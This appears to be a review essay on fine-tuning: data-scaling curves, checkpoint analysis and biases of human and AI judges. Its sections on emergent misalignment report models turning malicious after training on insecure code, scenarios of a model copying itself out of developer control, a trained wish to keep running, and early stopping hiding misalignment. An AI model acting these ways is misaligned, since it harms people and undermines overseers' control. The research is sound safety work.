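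The exponents are also hard to compare between models because they measure proportional gains. In coding, between 100 and 10,000 examples, the fitted curves rise from about 8 to 14 percent for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and from 33 to 40 percent for Llama 3. Both models gain roughly seven points, but Llama 2's exponent is more than three times as large because it starts from a much lower score.

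### Curves from 2025 and 2026

More recent experiments use harder tasks. In *SWE-Master*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter coding model to repair real software, using complete records of a stronger model reading a codebase, editing files and running tests until it had fixed a problem. The share of 500 real benchmark problems that the trained model solved rose from 6.2 percent without these records to 57.8 percent with about 60,000, with little improvement beyond about 48,000. The number of steps it needed per problem also fell from 115 to about 94 as the data increased.

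This plateau appears very late, possibly because the horizontal axis counts repeated records. Song and colleagues list only 12,567 records after filtering, and they trained for five passes over the data. Five passes come to about 63,000 samples, close to the 60,000 plotted. If the axis does count repeats, the curve flattened after nearly four passes over the same records. That would show that repetition had stopped helping, but not whether new records would have helped.

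With 500 test problems, the standard error is also about two percentage points, enough to hide a small continuing rise. The model could also do better than 57.8 percent, since reinforcement learning on similar problems, with a reward for fixes that passed every test, raised its score to 61.4 percent.

Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Learn from Context*, studied the ability to read a long document and apply its rules faithfully, which many models lack. They altered names and numbers in 3,515 public documents so that a model could not answer from memory, and had a much larger model write questions and worked answers about them. They then fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model on nested subsets of this data. The model solved 13.7 percent of a benchmark's tasks without this training, 20.2 percent after 1,000 examples and 22.8 percent after all 9,625, and the researchers saw no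 plateau.

The model looked competent long before it was. It scored 94.2 percent on a common test of following simple instructions before any of this training. Wu and colleagues describe the typical failure on the harder benchmark as an answer that seems plausible but fails a detailed check.

A model gets credit for a task only if it meets every requirement. If each task had ten independent requirements, a rise from 13.7 to 22.8 percent would mean that the model met each one 86 percent of the time instead of 82 percent. With partial credit, the curve might have looked nearly flat.

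The shape of the curve also depended on which model wrote the answers. When the answers to the same questions came from a different large model, GLM-5.2, the score was 19.2 percent with 3,000 samples and 19.8 percent with the full set, a difference smaller than the benchmark's standard error of about one point. The curve was therefore nearly flat, whereas it rose with the other teacher's answers.

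Yi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found a far earlier plateau in *SFT-TA*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on between 100 and 900 examples to find themes in interviews with parents of children who have a rare heart condition. Most of the improvement came between 100 and 300 examples, and they concluded that about 300 were enough. They measured the win rate, the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the fine-tuned model's output to a baseline's. With 100 comparisons per condition, the test could reliably detect only an advantage over chance of at least about 20 percentage points, so it would have missed a five-point improvement between 300 and 900 examples.

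Yi and colleagues had twelve themes written by human analysts. They trained the model on ten of them, each paraphrased thirty times, so the 300 examples contained only ten ideas and left the model little more to learn. The fine-tuned model used alone was in some respects worse than ordinary GPT-4o. Its themes overlapped much less from one run to the next, with a consistency score of 0.10 against 0.41 for GPT-4o. These results look like saturation on a narrow dataset, and they don't show how much varied data the task would need.

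Yi and colleagues chose the scale partly because of an earlier study of labeling interview text, *Text Annotation via Inductive Coding* (2025). That study reports that a measure of similarity to human labels leveled off after about 100 examples, but also that a model trained on an expanded set of 1,000 did significantly better than one trained on 600. Its results therefore support either an early or a late plateau, depending on which comparison is used.

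### Evidence for early saturation

Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) provide the strongest broad evidence that small datasets are enough. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape*, they trained 1,070 models from twelve base models of about 7 billion parameters, using ten datasets that covered conversation, mathematics, code and older language tasks. Models trained on 20,000 examples were not consistently more accurate than models trained on 1,000, and training on the larger sets sometimes seemed to move a model away from its best performance.

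The finding is unlikely to be a quirk of one dataset, but the comparison of training-set sizes was much smaller than the total suggests, with only three of the base models and two sizes. Harada and colleagues also tested the models on a wide range of benchmarks, many of them unrelated to a given training set. Another 19,000 coding exercises are unlikely to improve a model's knowledge of history and may damage it. More mathematical data could therefore steadily improve performance in mathematics, as Raghavendra and colleagues found, without producing a consistent gain across all the benchmarks.

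Two projects from 2025, s1 and LIMO, obtained strong results on difficult mathematics by fine-tuning models on about 1,000 carefully selected worked solutions or fewer. These results are strong evidence against any general rule that style takes a hundred examples and reasoning takes many thousands. The most likely explanation is that the starting models had already learned a lot of mathematics, so the examples mainly taught them to write out long solutions and check their work. Still, a high score from a small dataset does not show whether more data would raise the score further.

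Some scores may also rise with more fine-tuning data because the model is getting used to the kind of test, with little gain in underlying ability. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 56 base models. For the same amount of pretraining computation, models from after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher than older ones on a test of general knowledge and 19 points higher in school mathematics. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same large set of relevant practice questions, and both differences almost disappeared.

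The knowledge test gives the clearest evidence that the newer models were mostly better at multiple-choice questions and did not know much more. The test normally lists four answers, and the model picks a letter. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues instead checked which answer the model gave the highest probability as a continuation of the question, the newer models' advantage fell to less than one point.

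Part of the improvement that Raghavendra and colleagues measured could have the same source. Their private mathematics test rules out memorized questions as an explanation, but it has the same form as the public test. Their error analysis partly answers this concern, since accuracy kept rising after the visible format errors had gone.

But Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also found that becoming familiar with a type of question can take a lot of data. With no practice questions, only models with about as much pretraining as a 7-billion-parameter Pythia model scored above chance on the knowledge test. After 64,000 practice questions, models with about a twentieth of that pretraining did too. Performance kept improving as the number of questions rose from 6,400 to 16,000 and beyond. A small model can therefore need tens of thousands of examples to learn to handle a type of question, even though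 100 may be enough for learning to lay out an answer correctly.

### What separates early from late plateaus

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in the type of task. Scores level off early for format, tone and general helpfulness as rated by a judge, but late, or not within the available data, for tasks that require a chain of correct steps, such as repairing software or applying a document's rules. One mistake in the chain spoils the result, so gradual improvement at each step keeps raising the score long after the individual steps look good.

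The point at which performance levels off can depend on how it is measured, even with the same model and data. While training LIMA, Zhou and colleagues saw validation loss, which measures how well the model predicts held-out text, get worse as its answers improved. Relying on that loss would have led them to stop too soon, so they chose among saved copies of the model by reading answers to 50 prompts. Preference judgments can instead make a model look better than it is. Raghavendra and colleagues found that an AI judge usually preferred a chat-trained model's math answers to those of a model that was three times as accurate.

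A better base model needs fewer examples to reach a given score. On the fitted curves for mathematics, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 does as well after 100 examples as the 8-billion-parameter version does after about 2,500. It then keeps improving, from 53 to 86 percent over the full dataset. Strong pretraining therefore reduces the data needed to reach the plausible stage, but doesn't necessarily reduce the data needed to reach saturation by as much. The fit between model and data also matters. Harada and colleagues found that a dataset helped more when the base model could already predict its text well, and that this was a better guide to the dataset's benefit than how closely its subject matched the test.

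The diversity of the examples may be the most important factor in interpreting a flat curve. Zhou and colleagues got significantly better results from 2,000 Stack Exchange examples, where the questions are varied, than from 2,000 wikiHow examples, where every prompt asks how to do something. Raghavendra and colleagues similarly found that accuracy in following instructions rose faster with Conifer's demanding prompts than with the same number from Dolly.

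LIMA's 1,000 training examples each contained a single question and answer, and the model failed on 15 of 42 turns in longer conversations. After Zhou and colleagues added 30 conversations to the training set, it failed on only 1 of 46. The improvement is large, though the samples are small. Doubling the original dataset with more single questions would have added no conversations, so a learning curve drawn from such data could have been flat while the model still failed on a third of its turns in conversation.

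## Following a single training run from checkpoint to checkpoint

Data-scaling experiments need a separate model for each amount of data. Training one model and testing its checkpoints, the copies saved during training, takes less compute. This shows the order in which a model learns things and whether it later loses any of them, but it doesn't separate the effects of several things that change during training. During the first pass through a dataset, each step brings new examples, so data and training steps increase together. From the second pass on, only the steps increase. The learning rate usually changes as well, often falling toward zero. A checkpoint one-tenth of the way through is therefore not equivalent to a model trained on a tenth of the data, which would have finished with its own series of small updates.

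Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter base model on 20,480 long worked solutions to mathematics problems. One pass through the data took 80 steps and the full run took 640, so the last seven-eighths of the run repeated the same solutions. To separate the effect of repetition from that of new data, they compared three schedules of 640 steps each.

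| Distinct examples | Examples per step | Passes | Competition mathematics | Graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 20,000 | 256 | 8 | 66.0% | 63.3% |
| About 2,500 | 32 | 8 | 61.7% | 59.9% |
| About 20,000 | 32 | 1 | 48.0% | 46.8% |

The models in the bottom two rows processed the same number of examples, counting repeats. Eight passes over an eighth of the data beat a single pass over all of it by at least 13 points on both tests. With the number of passes equal, more varied data still helped, but by only three or four points. The model in the top row also processed eight times as many examples in total. Much of the rise in a checkpoint curve can therefore come from repetition, so a model that looks trained at step 50 and improves until step 500 did not necessarily need ten times the data.

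### What falling loss measures

Repetition also changes what training loss measures. Training loss is the model's prediction error on the examples it is learning from. On the first pass, the software measures this error before the model has learned from each example, so it works much like a test on unseen text. From the second pass on, the loss may be lower because the model has already trained on the same examples.

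In *Can LLMs learn from a single example?*, Howard and Whitaker (2023) reported that when they fine-tuned a model on multiple-choice science questions, the training loss dropped abruptly at the end of each pass, from 0.8 to 0.5 and then from 0.5 to below 0.2. They suspected a bug, but other developers had seen the same pattern, one of them with independently written code. Howard and Whitaker concluded that the model could memorize a question after seeing it once, although neural networks had traditionally needed many exposures.

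One experiment trained the model on the same questions twice, in the same order, raising and then lowering the learning rate during each pass. On the second pass, the loss fell sharply on questions first seen at a high learning rate, then rose on those first seen at a low one. A general improvement in answering science questions should have lowered the loss on both groups. Validation loss got worse during the sharp fall.

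Validation loss can worsen without the answers getting worse, though, as Zhou and colleagues had found with LIMA. In a three-pass run by Howard and Whitaker, the loss jumped during the last pass while accuracy on held-out questions kept improving. The model had become overconfident, and confident mistakes raise the loss sharply. If the probability it gives to the correct answer falls from 10 to 1 percent, the loss on that question doubles from 2.3 to 4.6, even though the model may have answered wrong both times.

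Falling training loss does not show that a model is generalizing or that it has stopped benefiting from training. The loss can fall because the model is memorizing, and even when it is close to zero, new examples or further passes may still improve the model's answers. Howard and Whitaker offered memorization as a hypothesis and invited alternatives. Later results from Ren and colleagues fit a less pessimistic view of repetition, since repeated passes improved their model's performance on problems outside its training data.

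### Checkpoints that look worse than the finished model

After one pass through the mathematics solutions, Ren and colleagues' model was much better at mathematics but worse than the base model at following instructions and answering open-ended questions. Someone who stopped there could have concluded, as some earlier researchers had, that this training damages other abilities. Over eight passes, most of the scores recovered and then exceeded the base model's.

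Early checkpoints wrote very long answers that kept exploring unproductive approaches, and the longest answers tended to coincide with the worst scores. Answers became shorter as performance recovered. The model had learned to imitate persistent reasoning before it could use it well. A 1.7-billion-parameter model given the same training kept writing long answers and gained little or nothing, so the recovery also depended on the base model.

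When training continued for sixteen passes at a high, constant learning rate, scores eventually fell on most tests, including mathematics. Even the standard training made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests. Rationalizations for answering, such as the assumption that a request was for educational purposes, appeared in 67 percent of the 14-billion-parameter model's responses to harmful requests, compared with 6 percent for the base model.

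Training on another model's writing can also make a model look incompetent. In experiments from 2026, researchers fine-tuned Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models on other models' answers to ordinary chat prompts. The fine-tuned models mostly kept their scores on multiple-choice and instruction-following tests, but some did much worse on mathematics that required long reasoning, even when the answers came from a stronger model. These models appeared to have lost the ability, but a small amount of further training on their own earlier answers to general chat prompts usually restored most of it.

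So few examples on unrelated subjects could hardly have retaught the student models mathematics. More likely, imitation had pushed them into an unfamiliar style of reasoning that they used badly. Giving a student the opening of an answer written by its earlier version also improved its performance. But when the researchers updated all the parameters of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, it regained only part of its lost performance.

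De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, reproduced the damage and tested its cause. They had either GPT-4.1 or the student model rewrite the same initial responses, which expressed concern for animals or a model's wish to keep running, with fuller reasons. The student kept more of its ability to answer graduate-level science questions when it trained on its own rewrites, but it learned the target behavior less strongly. Rewrites by Claude Sonnet 5 also reduced its science score, while those by a larger Qwen model did not, which suggests that similarity to the student's own writing matters more than the teacher's strength.

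They then examined a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned from Claude's responses to reason from a philosophy of impermanence. The training was meant to reduce self-interested misbehavior, which they measured in simulated scenarios involving murder and the model copying itself out of its developer's control. When they then trained the model on ordinary answers written by Qwen, its science score recovered but the safety behavior eroded. Mixing those answers in from the start preserved both. A developer who repairs a model's abilities with a little extra training therefore has to test its safety behavior again.

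### When more training does harm

More data can also make a model worse in ways that the training task does not reveal. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. The model learned to write insecure code but also gave malicious answers to 20 percent of a selected set of unrelated questions, sometimes saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

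In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (May 2026), Schreiber and Goldstein investigated when misalignment appears during fine-tuning. They trained twelve open models, with between 4 billion and 671 billion parameters, on 5,400 examples of insecure code. Each model made one pass through the data in about 40 steps, during which they saved about eight checkpoints. For comparison, they trained another copy of each model on secure code. To test for misalignment, they had the models complete 240 neutral sentence openings, three times each, and an AI judge scored the completions from 0 to 10. One opening was about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. A model trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while its counterpart trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun.

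They measured mastery of the task with a security score S for code written in response to held-out requests:

task progress = (S at the start − S at the checkpoint) ÷ (S at the start − S at the end).

Each of the twelve models had two training runs. Only two models became significantly misaligned in both runs, and three more in one. For each of these seven runs, Schreiber and Goldstein looked for the last "safe" checkpoint, where the model did not score significantly worse than its counterpart trained on secure code.

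| Model and run | Last safe step | Examples seen by then | Task progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, run 1 | 8 | About 1,000 | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, run 2 | 8 | About 1,000 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 36 | About 4,600 | 99% |
| Qwen3-235B, run 1 | 24 | About 3,100 | 97% |
| Qwen3-235B, run 2 | 12 | About 1,500 | 75% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 32 | About 4,100 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28 | About 3,600 | 87% |

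Stopping training early would have avoided detectable misalignment in five of the seven runs while keeping at least 90 percent of the task learning, and 93 percent on average. A reviewer judging DeepSeek-V3.1 at the plausible stage, after about 1,000 examples, would have found that it wrote insecure code competently and showed no measurable wider misalignment. After all 5,400 examples, its alignment score was 3 to 4 points below its counterpart's.

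Two features of the method weaken the result. Task progress is always 100 percent at the end of a run, however good or bad the model is, so 93 percent does not mean that the model was close to saturation. Also, "safe" means only that the test did not find a significant difference. At the end of one DeepSeek-V3.1-Base run, a gap of 1.34 points was not significant, so a checkpoint could be called safe despite a sizable change.

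The separation was much weaker when Schreiber and Goldstein trained the models on reckless medical advice. All twelve became misaligned. Eleven had a safe checkpoint, but on average 39 percent of the learning was complete at that point, and none reached 90 percent. The 39 percent cannot be compared directly with the 93 percent for code, because it measures the fall in training loss rather than skill at the task. The test also included questions about human safety, which are close to the subject of the training. Truthfulness lasted longer. It declined in seven models, and of the six that had a safe checkpoint, four kept at least 90 percent of the learning.

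### Can early stopping separate the two?

Betley and colleagues had doubted that early stopping would be enough. In their checkpoint experiment with a 32-billion-parameter coding model, the models trained on secure and insecure code diverged on the coding task before step 40 and in alignment at around step 40, but task performance kept improving afterwards. Their curves have much the same shape as those in the later study, and the disagreement is partly about how much task learning a developer should be willing to forgo. In Schreiber and Goldstein's results, the amount forgone was between zero and 25 percent of task progress, depending on the run.

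In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment usually increased as the loss on the training task fell. They varied the learning-rate schedule for one model trained on risky financial advice, looking for a run with low loss and little misalignment. When they used only 24 test questions, some runs seemed to have both a lower loss and an alignment score up to 19 points higher on a 100-point scale. With 200 or more questions, the largest such advantage was about 4 points, which showed that most of the apparent successes had been noise.

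These results do not rule out a useful stopping point, because loss can keep falling after skill at a task has leveled off. But they suggest that further training pushes models toward the broader change. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) reports that a generally misaligned model reaches a lower loss than one that misbehaves only on the training task. In *BLOCK-EM* (2026), constraining the model's internal activity prevented misalignment during one pass through the data, but misalignment eventually returned when training continued.

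A checkpoint that passes the test may also have misalignment that the test misses. Schreiber and Goldstein gave early-stopped models instructions designed to bring out bad behavior. When told to be evil, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 45 percent of the time, closer to the 36 percent for its counterpart trained on secure code than to the 74 percent for the fully trained model. The early-stopped Qwen3-235B, however, behaved almost as badly as its fully trained version under several such instructions. Stopping early apparently prevented the change in DeepSeek-V3.1 but only concealed it in Qwen3-235B.

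Apparent recoveries also need careful checking. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, first found that about 40 examples of good financial advice were enough to realign a misaligned model. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers matched their lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared. They tested only one model, but the result shows that a superficial difference between datasets can produce what looks like a change in values.

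### Deciding when to stop

A checkpoint curve can show when one behavior changed relative to another in a particular run, but only if the developer thought to measure both. Schreiber and Goldstein found a decline in alignment, truthfulness or both in 15 cases. Both declined in only five of these, so a developer tracking just one would often have missed a decline in the other.

A flat curve is weak evidence about whether more data would help. If the learning rate falls to zero, the curve must level off because the model can no longer change. A plateau after the first pass through the data is ambiguous in the same way as the plateau for Song and colleagues' coding model. Only training another copy on a larger dataset would show whether new examples help.

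Choosing the checkpoint with the best test score also tends to make it look better than it is. Suppose eight checkpoints all have a true failure rate of 10 percent, and a developer tests each on a separate set of 100 prompts. The lowest observed rate will typically be about 6 percent, just by chance. The developer needs to test the chosen checkpoint on new prompts to estimate its true failure rate.

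Some developers have no checkpoints to choose from. Schreiber and Goldstein could not get intermediate checkpoints of GPT-4o from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so they cut the learning rate to 3 percent of its default. This removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept 98 percent of the task performance. *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that a smaller learning rate can substantially reduce the loss of general abilities during fine-tuning.

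A developer also can't find a good stopping point in one run and reuse it in another. In two runs of Qwen3-235B on the same training data, the last safe checkpoint came at step 24 in one and step 12 in the other. A developer who stopped the second run at step 24 because of the first would have released a misaligned model.

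## What human raters and AI judges notice, and what they miss

Crowd workers and other language models often judge fine-tuned models, and researchers have tested how well these judges can tell a good answer from one that only looks good. The best-known test dates from 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release, when many developers were fine-tuning open models on ChatGPT's answers to copy it cheaply.

### The ChatGPT imitation study

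In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (2024), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and the first Llama, with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Their main dataset was ordinary conversation, with about 50,000 exchanges users posted online, 27,000 answers from a research collection and 10,000 from chat servers.

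Seventy-one crowd workers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. Three workers judged each pair, and the majority decided. The workers rated about 70 percent of the best model's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends but favored ChatGPT slightly more.

On standard tests of general knowledge, Wikipedia facts, programming and school mathematics, however, the models trained on conversations did no better than the base models, and on some they did worse. On the Wikipedia questions, the 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 20 to 15 percent, while ChatGPT scored 31 percent.

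One prompt, about how actor-critic methods (a family of reinforcement learning algorithms) improve on an older algorithm called REINFORCE, shows how both results are possible. ChatGPT and the imitation model both opened with an overview, listed numbered differences and closed with a summary. ChatGPT explained, mostly correctly, that actor-critic methods add a second network, the critic, whose estimates make learning steadier. The imitation model wrote that REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action, but REINFORCE has no critic. It also wrote that actor-critic methods learn the policy and the actor at the same time, but the actor is the policy. A reader new to the subject would have had little reason to prefer ChatGPT's answer.

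Gudibande and colleagues also measured how closely the models' style matched ChatGPT's. The last column of the table compares two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt.

| Feature of the answer | Base Llama | After 20 million tokens | After 150 million tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a list when ChatGPT's does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Contains a summary when ChatGPT's does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
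| Has an authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

The models picked up the confident tone first and the habit of using lists much later. The crowd workers' ratings leveled off early, so either the later changes in style mattered little to the workers or the test was too small to detect a difference. With 255 prompts, the standard error is about three percentage points.

More conversations left accuracy flat or lowered it, while a larger base model raised both accuracy and ratings. The study therefore shows that a weak base model can give a misleading impression. The results may look like the gap that the 2021 comment describes, but they don't show a model slowly converging on the target behavior. Gudibande and colleagues thought that data alone might close the difference, but only with a far more varied dataset, much closer in size to those used for pretraining.

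Narrow imitation worked much better. ChatGPT wrote 6,000 short factual questions and answers resembling those in the test, and training on these raised the 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 20 to 27 percent, nearly two-thirds of the way to ChatGPT's. Broad imitation also helped on some tasks. On news summaries, a score for overlap with human-written summaries rose from 22.1 to 28.7 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama, almost as much as after training on summaries alone. The models' output also became less toxic with more conversation data, as they learned to decline requests the way ChatGPT did.

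The factual test may exaggerate the harm from broad imitation. It counts only exact matches, so a model trained on conversations may be marked wrong for putting the right name inside a longer sentence. Gudibande and colleagues also removed programming prompts from the human evaluation because they were too hard for the crowd workers to check. They didn't count the errors in the answers that the workers rated, so the conclusion that the workers overlooked errors is a reasonable inference from two separate tests.

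### Errors that readers overlook

*Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) has since tested this more directly, using pairs of long factual answers from the same model, with one to three wrong names, dates or numbers planted in one answer of each pair. Human annotators called 18 percent of the comparisons ties and picked the more accurate answer in 77 percent of the rest. Guessing would give 50 percent, so 77 percent is about what we would expect if annotators noticed an error in slightly more than half of the pairs where they chose an answer and guessed in the others.

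Untrained readers can also mistake the form of a reply for its substance. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compares how crowd workers and experts judge messages of emotional support. In 48 percent of the conversations where experts judged a reply dismissive, at least one crowd worker thought it validated the other person's feelings or showed understanding.

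Presentation can still influence raters who check each sentence. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), participants rated a human's and an AI system's notes on ableist language. Sentence by sentence, they agreed with both about equally often, but overall 44 percent preferred the AI's notes and 23 percent the human's. The researchers attribute this to the AI's style and structure, which is plausible, though the preference figures alone cannot confirm it.

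### When the judge is another model

AI judges can make far more comparisons than people can, but they can also prefer the wrong answer. Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 1,000 general chat examples from LIMA and another on 1,000 school mathematics examples. They measured both models' accuracy, then had GPT-4o compare their answers using the judging prompt from the LIMA study. They did the same for two-fact questions.

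| | School mathematics | Two-fact questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the chat-trained model | 14.7% | 21% |
| Accuracy of the task-trained model | 46.5% | 36% |
| Judge preferred the chat-trained model | 84.4% | 20% |
| Judge preferred the task-trained model | 0.24% | 57% |
| Judge preferred neither | 14.2% | 23% |

GPT-4o must have preferred a wrong answer to a right one on at least 16 percent of the mathematics problems. The task-trained model was right and the chat-trained model was wrong on at least 32 percent of them, yet GPT-4o chose the chat-trained model's answer on all but about 16 percent. Its preference for the chat-trained model therefore can't come only from problems that both models got wrong.

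On the two-fact questions, GPT-4o favored the more accurate model. A high win rate can therefore reflect either accuracy or style, depending on the task. The difference may arise because a judge can recognize a wrong name immediately but has to redo a calculation to find a wrong sum.

More recent experiments isolate particular features of style. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five AI judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with markdown formatting such as headings, bold type and bullet points. The style-bias score is the share of pairs in which a judge preferred the formatted answer minus the share in which it preferred the plain one, so a judge with no preference would score zero. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.72, Claude Sonnet 4 0.68, Llama 3.3 0.40 and GPT-4o 0.10.

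Two people who judged 30 of these pairs preferred the formatted answer 57 percent of the time, compared with 73 to 97 percent for every AI judge except GPT-4o. Two people are too few to show how much people in general like formatting, and the AI judges are models from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

GPT-4o also showed almost no preference for or against answers that Soumik had padded with filler. If it judged the mathematics answers in a similar way, bullet points or length alone explain little of its strong preference for the chat-trained model. Fuller explanations or a more helpful tone may have mattered more.

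*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, collected human votes on 100 pairs of answers for each feature, and then tested AI judges and the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning. The AI judges preferred flattering answers about 75 to 85 percent of the time, while people chose them about half the time. Reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs that tested vagueness or jargon.

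Lists were an exception. Reward models disagreed with people on only about 15 percent of those pairs, because people liked lists too. This suggests that some of what looks like bias in a judge is a taste many readers share, although Soumik's two readers were nearly indifferent to lists.

### Correcting for length and style

One remedy is to change the judging procedure. When Soumik required step-by-step reasoning before a verdict, style bias fell from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. A more elaborate procedure, which added a scoring guide and showed each pair in both orders, raised Claude's agreement with human ratings from 58 to 69.5 percent, but its style bias rose slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73. A judge that agrees more often with people may therefore still reward formatting.

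Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models on extra pairs in which the answer with the exaggerated feature was always the worse one. This modestly reduced the models' disagreement with people, from 39.4 to 32.5 percent.

Public "arenas", where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote, use a statistical correction instead. A common form is

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + Σ γ_f × Δ_f).

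Each β measures how much voters favor one chatbot, Δ_f is the difference between the two answers in a feature such as length, and γ_f is the strength of voters' preference for that feature. The function σ turns the total into a probability. Ranking the chatbots by β alone adjusts for style.

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes an early use of style control on the site Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o-mini fell below most leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. In April 2025, style control moved a chat version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick from second place to fifth, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*. Willison (2025) quotes the arena's statement that Meta had customized this version to optimize for human preference. The ordinary version then ranked about 32nd, according to a social media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick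 AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Style control had removed only a small part of the difference between the two versions, though some of that difference may have been real quality.

The most detailed recent evidence comes from *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), which analyzed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. In a statistical model that included formatting, length and language, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11 percent higher odds of winning. For two otherwise evenly matched answers, that raises the chance of winning from 50 to about 53 percent. Vocabulary variety had a larger effect, raising the odds by 17 percent.

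Bold text raised the odds of winning a vote by 16 percent after a single question but by only 3 percent in conversations with several turns, while the effect of vocabulary variety hardly changed. Readers can see bold text at a glance but have to read the response to notice varied vocabulary. Perhaps formatting matters less to people who have spent longer with a chatbot, but users choose whether to continue a conversation, so those who continue may differ in other ways from those who stop.

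The full correction moved 36 of 116 chatbots by at least ten places, including GPT-5.3, which rose 43, but the new order was not clearly better. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of benchmark performance. The rank correlation was 0.72 for the raw list, 0.70 after the correction for formatting and 0.64 after the full correction. The formatting correction slightly reduced the ranking's agreement with all seven capability measures they used, though chance could explain each difference.

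Capable models may also present their answers better, in which case the correction removes real quality along with bias. Chen, Chiang and Li (2025) gave a similar warning in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, when they added emoji and emotional tone to Chatbot Arena's controls. Separating the two explanations would take more than votes. It would require an experiment in which people judge the same content in different styles.

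Corrections for length in automated comparisons have limits too. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) rechecks results from AlpacaEval, a benchmark scored by an AI judge. All three judges tested preferred a smaller Qwen model to a larger one, and this surprising result held under two kinds of length adjustment. Another ordering depended on the judge and the adjustment.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that removing the overall correlation between length and reward can still leave a reward model favoring longer or shorter answers to the same prompt. Correcting for length within each prompt brought only a small gain on school mathematics problems, where right answers are easy to check. The reward models chose correct answers 62.8 percent of the time, compared with 61.2 percent under an overall correction.

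### When style is the goal

A preference for style is not a mistake if the developer wants style. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) tested readers' preferences in such a case, using imitations of 50 well-known authors. People from leading graduate writing programs wrote passages of up to 450 words in each author's style. AI models wrote competing passages, first from a prompt with 20 sample excerpts. For 30 living authors, the researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o on each author's complete works. Readers compared the passages without knowing which ones people had written.

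The table gives the approximate share of comparisons in which readers preferred the AI's passage. The figures for prompting were converted from the paper's odds ratios.

| Readers | Prompted: style match | Prompted: quality | Fine-tuned: style match | Fine-tuned: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 trained writers | 29% | 27% | 74% | 58% |
| 516 general readers | 51% | 57% | 80% | 70% |

General readers already liked the quality of the prompted passages, but the trained writers rejected them. In a January 2026 University of Michigan interview, *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it*, Dhillon explains that these experts noticed stock metaphors and overexplained emotions, while other readers gave more weight to clarity and flow. After fine-tuning, the experts often preferred the AI's passages too. Their judgment is much stronger evidence than a casual impression, because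 they judged style with the author's original passage beside them.

Judging by the price the researchers quote, the training runs ranged from roughly 0.9 million to 11 million tokens, yet models trained on more text did not imitate their authors noticeably better. If this means that extra text soon stops improving the imitation, the gap between looking trained and being trained is small for this task. But the comparison is between different authors, some of whom may be easier to imitate, and nobody trained a model on increasing portions of one author's work. Dhillon also describes one exception, Tony Tulathimutte, whose style the model still had difficulty matching. He attributes this partly to Tulathimutte having written fewer books and partly to his use of internet slang and abrupt changes of tone.

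The test used only one passage from each fine-tuned model, so the results do not show how often a model would produce a bad one. Short passages also show little about whether a model can sustain a plot. Dhillon expects fine-tuned models to carry an author's voice into longer work before they can write a strong novel without guidance.

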